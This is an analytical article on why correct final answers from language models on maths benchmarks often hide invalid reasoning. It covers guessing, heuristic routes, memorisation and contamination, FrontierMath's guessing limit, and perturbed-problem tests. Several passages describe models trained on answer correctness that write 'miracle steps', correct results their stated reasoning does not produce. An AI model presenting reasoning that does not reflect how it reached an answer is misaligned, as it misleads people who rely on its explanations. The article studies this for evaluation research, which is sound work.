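Llama's later attempts did little better than guesses made without reading the problem. When Yona and colleagues took only ten answers from the model and the other 990 from the list, the score was 91%. Taking all 1,000 from the model raised it by just six percentage points. The researchers suspect that a model either knows the answer or can't do much better than informed guessing.

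The comparison slightly favors the list, because the list never repeats an answer, while a model making 1,000 attempts repeats many of its answers. A model that does worse than the list over 1,000 attempts may still do better on a single attempt.

On a second test, of factual questions about people, places and other entities, the researchers made a separate list of answers for each type of question. With enough guesses, guessing from these lists beat the models. Some types of question have few possible answers, so knowing the type narrows the choice considerably. Yona and colleagues also give the example of a question asking which land mammal has the longest tail. "Giraffe" is not a common answer in any training set, but someone who works through the known land mammals will eventually guess it.

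### Valid and invalid solutions behind the correct answers

Yona and colleagues then read ten of Pythia-12B's responses that had the correct final answer. In nine of them, the reasoning was wrong. In one problem, Josh and Mike cycle towards each other from homes 13 miles apart. Josh rides for twice as long as Mike at four-fifths of Mike's speed, and the question is how far Mike has ridden when they meet. Josh covers 8/5 of Mike's distance, so Mike has ridden 13 ÷ 2.6 = 5 miles. The model wrote that Josh had ridden 2 × 5 = 10 miles and Mike 4x miles, set 10 equal to 4x, and concluded that x = 5. That equation gives x = 2.5, and nothing in the reasoning seems to justify the 5.

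Brown and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with a different model on easier problems. According to Yona and colleagues, Brown's team read 105 correct responses by Llama-3-8B to grade-school word problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

The difference in priors is enough to explain this. After a correct answer, the odds of a valid solution are the prior odds divided by g, the chance that an unsound attempt reaches the right answer. If one correct answer in ten has a valid solution, the odds after a correct answer are 1 to 9, so the prior odds are g/9. If g is 1 in 100 for Pythia-12B, the model gives a valid solution about once in 900 attempts, which is plausible for a weak model on hard problems.

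For nine correct answers in ten to have valid solutions, the prior odds must be 9g. If g is again 0.01, a prior of 8% is enough. Grade-school answers are mostly small whole numbers and may be easier to guess, but even if g is 0.1, a prior of 47% is enough. So if Llama-3-8B is reasonably good at grade-school word problems, most of its correct answers will have valid solutions, even if its guesses are right more often than Pythia's.

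Ten responses are a small sample, compatible with a true share of invalid solutions anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, but not with the share of under 10% for Llama-3-8B. The two checks also used different models and different problems, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the weaker model and how much from the harder problems.

### Repeated attempts

If a solver without a valid solution makes k independent attempts at a problem, all of them fail with probability (1 − g)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

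1 − (1 − g)^k

| g | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a solver always gives a valid solution on a fifth of the problems and can only guess on the rest, with g = 0.01, a correct answer on a single attempt means a 96% chance that the solver can really do the problem. If the marker counts a problem as solved when any of ten attempts is right, that chance falls to 72%. With a hundred attempts it is 28%, not much higher than the 20% before any attempt.

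After a hundred attempts at every problem, each problem the solver can do has produced a hundred correct responses, and each of the others has produced one on average. A correct response drawn at random from all of these still has a 96% chance of being valid. But if someone wants one worked solution per problem and keeps one correct response for each problem that has any, only 28% of the responses kept will be valid.

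It also matters whether the solver learns that an attempt was wrong. If a homework website allows three tries at a four-option question, a pupil who guesses can avoid repeating a wrong option and has a 75% chance of getting the point. Three independent guesses would succeed 58% of the time.

The value of g in the formula should be the one for the particular problem, not an average over the test. If Pythia-160M had had a 0.27% chance on every MATH problem, 10,000 attempts at each would almost certainly have found every answer, but they found only 57%. On many of the other problems, the model's chance must have been far below its average, presumably because the correct answer was not among those it tends to produce.

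A marker can also make guessing harder by repeating a question and requiring a correct answer every time. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, altered each question's answer choices by shuffling them, dropping some, or adding "none of the above". A five-option question had 26 altered versions, and under the strictest scoring rule a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly. On a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points under this rule.

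A blind guesser has almost no chance of answering all 26 versions of a question correctly. But a solver who knows the answer and gets 0.5% of versions wrong will also fail about 12% of the questions, so a ten-point drop may not be due to guessing. A model that has memorised the right answer, or reaches it by the same faulty argument each time, can pass every version.

### When wrong answers coincide

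Agreement between repeated attempts would be strong evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers scattered. Althoubi measured how much they do with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n attempts at a problem are wrong and n_x of them give the wrong answer x, the index is:

C = Σ n_x(n_x − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose a model gets six attempts wrong, giving the answer 12 four times, 7 once and 30 once. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong attempts, and 4 × 3 = 12 of those pairs match, so C is 12/30 = 0.4. Althoubi averages C over all problems on which a model gave at least two wrong answers in its eight attempts.

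The Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so Althoubi could switch the reasoning on and off without changing anything else about the model. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two models tested, Qwen3-8B, next to the value that evenly spread errors would produce. AIME is an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

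| Test | Possible wrong answers | C if errors were even | C, reasoning off | C, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 9 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| AIME | 999 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| MATH-500 | no limit | near 0 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

With reasoning on, the model's wrong answers to AIME problems match each other about as often as they would if there were only four to choose from. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons (two models on five tests), by 0.04 to 0.43. On MATH-500, it also cut the number of different answers Qwen3-8B produced from 522 to 339.

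A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so the problems it still gets wrong may simply be ones with a more tempting wrong answer. On MATH-500, only 25 problems qualified for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, against 117 with it off. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems the model had gotten wrong at least twice in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, but in the other nine the index rose by nearly as much as before. The individual differences are uncertain and the ten comparisons are not fully independent, so the consistent direction is better established than the size of any one effect.

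When wrong answers cluster, agreement between two attempts is weaker evidence that both are right. Two right answers always agree, and two wrong ones agree with probability C, so agreement multiplies the odds of "both right" against "both wrong" by 1/C. That factor would be 9 on a ten-option test with evenly spread errors, but it is about 1.3 with Qwen3-8B's index of 0.75. Disagreement still proves that at least one of the answers is wrong.

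Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where agreement among its sampled answers was above 0.8. This figure is approximate because the samples came from students' own runs, with no record of the exact model version. Ding also found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the options' positions. Reordering the options lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29.

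In Althoubi's data, a majority vote among eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single attempt on the MATH-500 problems, whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning could make voting less useful, because votes can't remove an error that most of the attempts share. But this was roughly offset by a drop in the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts are correct, where voting is most likely to pick a wrong answer. These made up 37% of all problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on.

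The collision index, C, describes only the wrong answers, so it is compatible with any success rate and does not estimate g. If a model without a valid solution always gives the same wrong answer to a problem, C is 1 and g is 0. If it gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, C is still 1 but g is 0.6. However, when answers cluster, extra attempts add less than the formula for independent guesses suggests, because the model keeps repeating the same few answers.

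### FrontierMath's limit on guessing

The research group Epoch AI designed its benchmark FrontierMath to keep g small. It has several hundred original problems, which typically take specialists hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, explain that the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so the chance of guessing one "without the mathematical work" is below 1%. Reviewers check each problem for shortcuts, and a program accepts only exact answers.

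Epoch AI later added a harder set called Tier 4. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who helped write Tier 4, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. A blind guess would succeed about once in 10^20 tries. The 1% limit is rightly much more cautious, because a solver who understands part of the problem may be able to narrow the answer to a few candidates.

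Suppose that g is 0.01, the most that the limit allows, and that valid solutions always end in the correct answer. Every wrong answer then comes from an unsound attempt, and there is one lucky answer for every 99 wrong ones. With a as the accuracy, the lucky share of the correct answers is:

g/(1 − g) × (1 − a)/a

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested answered more than 2% of the problems correctly. If a guess is right 1% of the time, a model that scores 2% could have guessed about half of its correct answers, and a model that scores 1% could have guessed all of them without producing a valid solution.

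OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 97.6% on the revised Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised set has 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of the 41 private ones. With only one wrong answer, the same calculation gives about 0.01 expected lucky guesses in the whole run, or about one in 4,000 of the correct answers. The 2024 models faced a different and easier set of problems, so comparing the two scores does not directly measure progress.

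A running total of problems that any model has ever solved needs more caution. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, and that the total across all models was then 17. That total is a form of pass@k in which k grows with every new test. At g = 0.01, a problem that no model can really solve has a 63% chance of being counted within a hundred independent attempts.

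These calculations fail if unsound attempts succeed more than 1% of the time. That limit covers guessing without the mathematical work. A model that does most of the work and then assumes a step it can't prove still has no valid solution, but its chance of getting the right answer could be far above 1%. According to henry (2026), in the Chinese article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems when the set appeared in 2025, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. An unproved assumption can also lower g. One Tier 4 author told Epoch AI that models seemed to fail his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, which would have shown them that the matter was more subtle.

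The table shows what share of correct answers would lack valid solutions for higher values of g. Some combinations are impossible because the score can't be lower than g.

| g | Score of 2% | Score of 31% | Score of 97.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | impossible | 24% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | impossible | impossible | 22% |

The 1% limit on g matters much more at a middling score than at a near-perfect one. If g is really 0.1, a quarter of the correct answers behind GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% could lack a valid solution, instead of one in 45. If half of all unsound attempts succeeded (g = 0.5), only about one of GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct answers would lack a valid solution, and at g = 0.9 about nine would. A heuristic that found the right answer 97.6% of the time would produce the same score as Astra's without any valid solutions, so a marker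 who wants to rule that out has to look at how the model reached its answers.

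## Heuristic routes that reach the right answer

An AIME answer can be any of a thousand whole numbers, and *An historical overview of the influence of technology on mathematical competitions* (2024) states that students are very unlikely to guess one correctly. But an unsound method can be more likely than a guess to reach the right answer, however many wrong answers are possible.

A heuristic route is an unproved method that is more likely than blind guessing to give the correct answer. With a good enough heuristic, g can be close to 1 even if the question has a thousand possible answers, or infinitely many.

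### Five heuristic routes

One route is to extend a pattern from small cases. Mang and colleagues gave several leading models a problem about a triangle of numbers. Each row begins and ends with 1, and every other entry is 1 more than the sum of the two entries above it, so the third and fourth rows are 1, 3, 1 and 1, 5, 5, 1. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2,023. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked out the first rows, found that the sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit, and inferred that the last digits repeat. They do repeat every 20 rows, so row 2,023 has the same last digit as row 3, which is 5. But neither model proved the repetition, and one match doesn't establish it. The sums of rows 1 and 7 also end in the same digit, and inferring a six-row cycle from that match would give the wrong answer, 1. A proof could use the fact that row n adds up to 2^n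 − n.

Another route is to assume that the symmetric case is the extreme one. Suppose a farmer with 20 metres of fencing wants the rectangular pen with the largest area. Making all four sides equal gives 25 square metres. This is right, because sides of 5 + d and 5 − d enclose 25 − d², but a pupil who assumes a square has not shown this. If the farmer can instead divide the fencing between two square pens or use it all for one, the same assumption suggests two equal pens. Their total area is 12.5 square metres, which is the smallest possible total. A single pen gives the largest, 25 square metres.

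A solver can also guess the form of a formula and fit it to a few values. Adding up the first one, two and three whole numbers gives 1, 3 and 6. The quadratic through these values is n(n + 1)/2, which correctly gives 5,050 for the first hundred. Adding up squares instead gives 1, 5 and 14. The quadratic through those values gives 28 for the fourth sum, but the correct sum is 30 because the true formula is a cubic. Fitting a formula is a valid method only if the solver has first proved what kind of formula it must be.

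Sometimes errors cancel. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that gives a probability as 9/20 when the true value is 7/22. The problem asked for the numerator plus the denominator, and the solution still reached the correct sum of 29 because its numerator was 2 too high and its denominator 2 too low. Fourteen fractions between 0 and 1, in lowest terms, have that sum.

A wrong analysis can just as easily give the right answer to a game problem from AIME 2024. Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n, with Alice going first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Solvers must find how many positive integers n up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. He can do so when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5, which is true of 404 + 405 = 809 numbers. A solver who wrongly concludes that the remainders are 0 and 1, 0 and 3, or 0 and 4 also gets 809.

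The last route is to recall the answer. One problem is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors other than 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly and answered 7. A solver who only remembers the 7 would also give it for 2^36, where the answer is 8.

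### One method, many success rates

A heuristic's success rate means little unless the set of problems is specified. Striking out the shared digit b turns any fraction of the form (10a + b)/(10b + c) into a/c, as when 16/64 becomes 1/4. With nonzero digits, 360 such fractions are below 1. The result equals the original fraction when c(9a + b) = 10ab, which is true only for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method therefore succeeds on 4 of the 360 fractions, or about 1%, but its success rate on 16/64 alone is 100%.

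The value of g depends on both the method and the problem. Suppose half of a class can simplify fractions and the other half strike out shared digits. If the marker knows only that a pupil got a randomly chosen fraction right, the probability that the pupil's solution is valid is 0.99. If the marker knows that the fraction was 16/64, the probability is 0.5, the same as before the pupil answered.

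Another example is the well-known problem of finding the greatest number of regions a circle can be divided into by joining every pair of n points on it with a straight line. For one to five points, the answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which strongly suggests doubling, but for six points the answer is 31. Each line adds one region, plus one for every earlier line it crosses, and each set of four points produces one crossing. Six points give 15 lines and 15 crossings, so there are 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 regions.

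Another pupil might distrust doubling and fit the simplest polynomial to all the values so far. The table shows each rule's prediction for each value, based on the values before it.

| Points | True number of regions | Doubling | Fitted polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 31 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 57 | 64 | 57 |
| 8 | 99 | 128 | 99 |

With five points, the doubling rule gives the right answer and the guessed polynomial does not. With six or more, the polynomial is right and doubling is wrong, because the true formula is a polynomial of degree four, which five values determine. A correct answer for six points therefore rules out the doubling rule but not the guessed polynomial.

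When unsound solvers use different methods, g is the share of them whose method gives the right answer to this problem:

g = Σ w(h) r(h)

Here w(h) is the share of unsound attempts that use method h, and r(h) is 1 if h gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 30% of a class can solve the circle problem. Of the rest, 60% double, 10% fit a polynomial, and 30% reach no answer. With five points, g is 0.6, and a correct answer raises the probability of a valid solution only from 0.30 to 0.42. With six points, g is 0.1, and the probability rises to 0.81. Adding the sixth point makes a correct answer much stronger evidence, though it hardly changes the number of possible answers.

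### Six kinds of flaw in one model's solutions

To find out which routes a model takes in practice, Mang and colleagues collected 680 responses, four to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another American competition), MATH-500 and the olympiad collection OlympiadBench. They used a version of Qwen3-4B that they had trained to get final answers right. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then classified the false positives by hand and added notes on any that didn't fit the list.

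| Kind of flaw | What the solution does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, in a problem where it isn't | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets the right number from an invalid derivation | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests a few cases and declares the rule general | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct result after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
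| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that doesn't affect the final answer | 15 |

One response can have several of these flaws. On a problem about finding pairs of functions, the model tried two pairs that failed and then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked the pair only for n = 1, claimed that no other pair worked, and made a calculation error that did not affect the answer.

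The number of false positives from each route depends on how often the model took it and how often it led to the right answer. Forgetting to check for zero seldom changes the answer, so most solutions with that flaw will be false positives. Invalid derivations should reach the right answer by coincidence much less often. If they succeeded only as often as striking out digits does on an average fraction, the model would have needed about 2,000 attempts to produce 22 coincidences, roughly three times the number of responses. They must have succeeded more often than that on these problems, perhaps because several wrong arguments led to the same number, as in the token game.

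### Where unexplained answers come from

In one example of a miracle step, the model set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line wrote x = 73, which was correct. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had the answer and tested this with their direct-answer experiment. The experiment's 64 candidates came from beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once.

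The candidates included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems in each set. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's solution had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds of false positive. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorisation during training contributes significantly. They argue mainly by elimination, considering whether the problems were simple, the answers were guessable, or the model used approximate methods, and finding none of these explanations sufficient.

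They argue against simplicity by pointing out that the model solves fewer than 20% of the competition-level problems in a single attempt, even with reasoning. But 64 candidates give it many more chances, and false positives come only from problems it answered correctly, which will tend to be easier than the rest. Models can also do some calculation without writing it down. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly, got 69% of randomly generated simple arithmetic problems right, problems it is unlikely to have memorised.

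Mang and colleagues argue against guessing as an explanation by citing the size of the answer spaces. Sixty-four blind guesses would cover only 6.4% of the possible AIME answers, far less than the model achieved. However, Yona and colleagues' test of a list of common answers on MATH showed that blind guessing is too weak a comparison. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5 model that correctly answered "80" to a competition problem although nothing in its reasoning led there. The paper attributes this to a lucky guess, probably helped by such answers usually being whole numbers.

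The evidence against approximate methods is the weakest part of the case. Mang and colleagues print some of the 64 candidates for three AIME problems. They argue that the numbers range widely and suit each problem, so the model must be drawing on relevant knowledge instead of guessing naively. That seems right, but relevant knowledge need not include the answer. In the token game problem, whose answer is 809, the candidates include 1,012, 506, 1,518, 675 and 404. These are within one of a half, a quarter, three quarters, a third and a fifth of 2,024, the largest stack in the question, and the right answer is about two fifths of it.

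Another of the three problems gives a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13 and asks for the product of two of its sides, which is 468. Mang and colleagues print 13 candidate answers, 12 of which are multiples of 13. There are only 76 multiples of 13 below 1,000, so a model that mostly proposed these would have a good chance of including 468 among 64 candidates even if it had never seen the problem. The lists suggest a heuristic much more than they suggest memorization.

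Wu and colleagues found better evidence for memorisation by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, did so in 3.8% and 2.4% of cases, respectively. The Qwen model also completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of those from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025 or the newly released LiveMathBench. It answered 2% of the shortened LiveMathBench problems correctly.

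This pattern is hard to explain unless the older problems were in the training data. *MathArena* (2025) found a similar sign in test scores. Many models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than expected from their AIME 2025 results, and one did about 40% better.

Still, Wu and colleagues tested an earlier family of models than the Qwen3 model that Mang and colleagues used. A model that has seen a problem can also reconstruct the whole question and then solve it, rather than recall the answer. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time when the researchers removed the question and left only the facts. The paper attributes this to memory, partly because the models' reasoning was the same as on the full problems. But if a problem says how many apples someone sold and at what price, a reader can often guess the question.

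Memorisation probably accounts for some of the miracle steps, but the direct-answer experiment can't show how many. It tests whether the model has access to the answer, which could come from memory, silent calculation or a good heuristic. The gap between 83% and 63% is compatible with all three. The gap may also be imprecise, because if the 83% comes from the 21 miracle steps in the table, four fewer hits would have closed it. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as correlational and say that the rival explanations may also contribute.

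Changing the numbers would help distinguish memory from the two-fifths shortcut. If the token game allowed stacks of up to 3,000 tokens, a model relying on memory would still answer 809, while one that takes two fifths of the largest stack would answer 1,200, which is correct.

### Altered versions as evidence

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, ran this kind of test on grade-school problems. They took the problems that three models had answered correctly without written reasoning in at least one of ten tries, and changed one number in each, intending to change the answer. In English, the models still gave the old answer for 27% to 32% of the problems. Not all of these answers came from memory, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems. When they reworded the problems but kept the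 numbers, the models got 70% to 86% right. Most of the answers given without written reasoning therefore seem to have come from silent calculation. On AIME problems, the same models rarely had the right answer before writing it out, so silent calculation is less likely to explain the results on the harder problems that Mang and colleagues used.

Altered versions of a problem can also show whether a solver has a general method. If an unsound method succeeds on each version with probability g, independently of the others, and a valid method always succeeds, then k correct answers multiply the odds that the solver's method is valid by (1/g)^k. With g = 0.5, one correct answer raises the probability of a valid method from 0.2 to 0.33, and six correct answers raise it from 0.2 to 0.94.

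In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such versions. They replaced the numbers in a question with named quantities and asked GPT-4o to write a program that solves it. They then ran the program on the original numbers and kept it only if it gave the reference answer. This left 1,121 programs from 2,000 grade-school problems in GSM8K, and 268 from 1,000 MATH problems. Each program can compute the answers to any number of new versions.

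The programs are solutions that passed final-answer grading, so their quality shows how far a correct answer can be trusted. Three experts checked 100 cases from each collection and found 92 sound for GSM8K and 83 for MATH. Yu and colleagues report these as the shares of programs with correct reasoning, but the true shares may be slightly higher because some of the faults were impossible new values, such as a negative quantity where only a positive one makes sense. The figures are also uncertain by several percentage points because each sample had only 100 cases. Still, at least a few programs got the right answer on the original numbers through reasoning that fails on others.

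Yu and colleagues then gave four language models five new versions of each problem. GPT-4o's accuracy with written-out steps fell from 94% on the original GSM8K problems to 76% on the new versions, and from 84% to 51% on MATH. It got all five versions right for 59% of the GSM8K problems and 34% of the MATH problems, which Yu and colleagues treat as a measure of how many problems the model truly understands.

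That is too harsh, because a solver who knows the method but slips on 5% of versions will get all five right only 77% of the time, and a faulty program may supply wrong reference answers. Together, these errors would lower the score of a solver who understands everything to about 71% on GSM8K and 64% on MATH. GPT-4o scored well below both, so it probably relied on something less than a general method for many problems, unless the new numbers made slips much more common.

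An influential test called GSM-Symbolic used 100 GSM8K problems, with 50 versions of each that changed the names and numbers, and 25 models did worse on the new versions. Its creators concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all fairly small, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so its errors seem to have been in the arithmetic rather than in choosing what to calculate. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except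 patterns learned in training.

Newer models have less trouble with these versions. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.3 percentage points lower on altered grade-school problems and failed on the new version of only 1.8% of them. But *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still score lower on some altered competition problems, which are harder.

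### When one heuristic fits every version

The multiplication rule assumes that success on one version tells us nothing about whether an unsound method will succeed on the next. Suppose instead that a tenth of unsound solvers have a heuristic that works on every version, and that the others succeed 40% of the time on each. The probability that an unsound solver gets k versions right is then:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4^k

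For a single version this probability is 0.46. Treating six versions as independent would give a probability of 0.46^6, or about 1 in 106, for six successes and would raise a prior of 0.2 to 0.96. The true probability of six successes is about 0.104, so the prior rises only to 0.71. The odds can never grow by more than a factor of 10, however many versions the solver gets right, because the tenth with the lucky heuristic never fail.

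Mang and colleagues give an example of such a heuristic. One round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds and six rounds both return any point to its starting position, so the model's answer of (−7, −1) was correct. The same mistake gives the right answer whenever the number of rounds is a multiple of three. For five rounds ending at the same point, it gives (−7, 1) instead of (7, 3). A correct answer to the five-round version is therefore better evidence of a valid solution than correct answers to any number of versions with multiples of three.

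In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built this distinction into a test by altering 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. The original method still works after the simple alterations but fails after the hard ones, which change just as few words. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple versions and 78% on the hard ones. GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39%. If tested only on the simple versions, o1-mini's methods would have looked reliable.

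In one of the original problems, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the second person must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 possible orders qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the problem as the original one and answered 1/12.

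The hard versions also require more difficult mathematics, so misapplied methods explain only some of the lower scores. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or answers. The samples are small and the models are now old, but they show that a model can have a sound method for one problem and still misapply it to another.

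The most useful altered version is one for which the suspected heuristic and a valid method give different answers. The marker has to think of the heuristic first to find such a version, and sometimes none exists. A pupil who fits a degree-four polynomial to the first five values of the circle problem will get every later version right, because the guessed formula is correct. The marker would have to ask why the formula has degree four to discover that the pupil has no proof.

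## Answers that prove themselves, and shortcuts that are sound

A pupil who guesses that 8,051 is 83 × 97 has nothing more to prove, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers. A guessed formula for the circle problem still needs a proof.

This answer is self-certifying, meaning that a reader can confirm it directly, without the reasoning that produced it. The marker needs no reference answer and doesn't have to consider how strong the pupil is or how often guesses succeed. If the pupil writes out the multiplication, the response is also a valid solution, even though the factors came from a guess.

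### What an answer establishes by itself

Most answers establish less than this.

| Question | Answer | What a reader can check directly | What still needs an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers | 83 × 97 | The product is 8,051 | Nothing |
| Find a root of x³ − 2x − 4 = 0 | 2 | 8 − 4 − 4 = 0 | Nothing |
| Is 8,053 prime? | Yes | Nothing | No prime up to 89 divides it |
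| How many primes are there below 1,000? | 168 | Nothing | The count is complete and has no false entries |
| What is the largest rectangular pen with 20 metres of fencing? | 5 m by 5 m | The pen uses 20 metres of fencing | No other pen is larger |
| For which positive whole numbers n is 2^n − 7 a perfect square? | 3, 4, 5, 7, 15 | Each of the five works | There are no others |

One answer to a yes-or-no question is often easier to prove than the other. A solver asked whether 8,051 is prime can answer "no" and prove it by giving the factors. There is no equally short proof that 8,053 is prime.

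An example can show only that a maximum is at least a certain size. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. The model wrote that a certain formula was "known" to give the maximum, tried it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038. Even if it had drawn a trip of the claimed length, it would have needed an argument about all possible trips to rule out a longer one.

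Sometimes a theorem guarantees that no solutions are missing. A cubic equation has at most three roots, so someone who checks that 1, 2 and 3 all satisfy x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 has found every root, no matter how they got them.

### A list that might be incomplete

Most solvers of the last problem in the table have no such theorem at hand. Trying small values of n gives 3, 4, 5 and 7, since 8 − 7 = 1², 16 − 7 = 3², 32 − 7 = 5² and 128 − 7 = 11². The values from 8 to 14 all fail. A solver who stops at 14 submits only correct values, but the answer is still wrong because it omits 15, for which 2^15 − 7 = 32,761 = 181².

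A solver who continues the search to 1,000 finds no solutions beyond 15 and submits the correct list. But this search is no better as a proof than the one that stopped at 14. Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 that the list ends at 15, and Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948.

For even n, the proof takes a few lines. Write n as 2m and call the square x², with x positive. Then:

7 = 2^(2m) − x² = (2^m − x)(2^m + x)

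Since 7 is prime, the two brackets must be 1 and 7. They add up to 8, which is twice 2^m, so 2^m = 4 and n = 4. This factorisation isn't available for odd n, and the proof is much harder.

A computer search that goes past 14 always gives the correct list, so g is 1 for that method, and the list is no evidence that the solver could prove it correct.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Alpöge had used the AI model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

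The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which in three dimensions take each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its partial derivatives, measures how the map stretches space near each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby points go to different places, so the map is reversible locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

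Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check it, a reader first computes the nine partial derivatives and combines them into the determinant. Every term containing x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao notes that more than a thousand terms would have to cancel for a general map of this degree. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to find a counterexample.

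The reader then needs two points that the map sends to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

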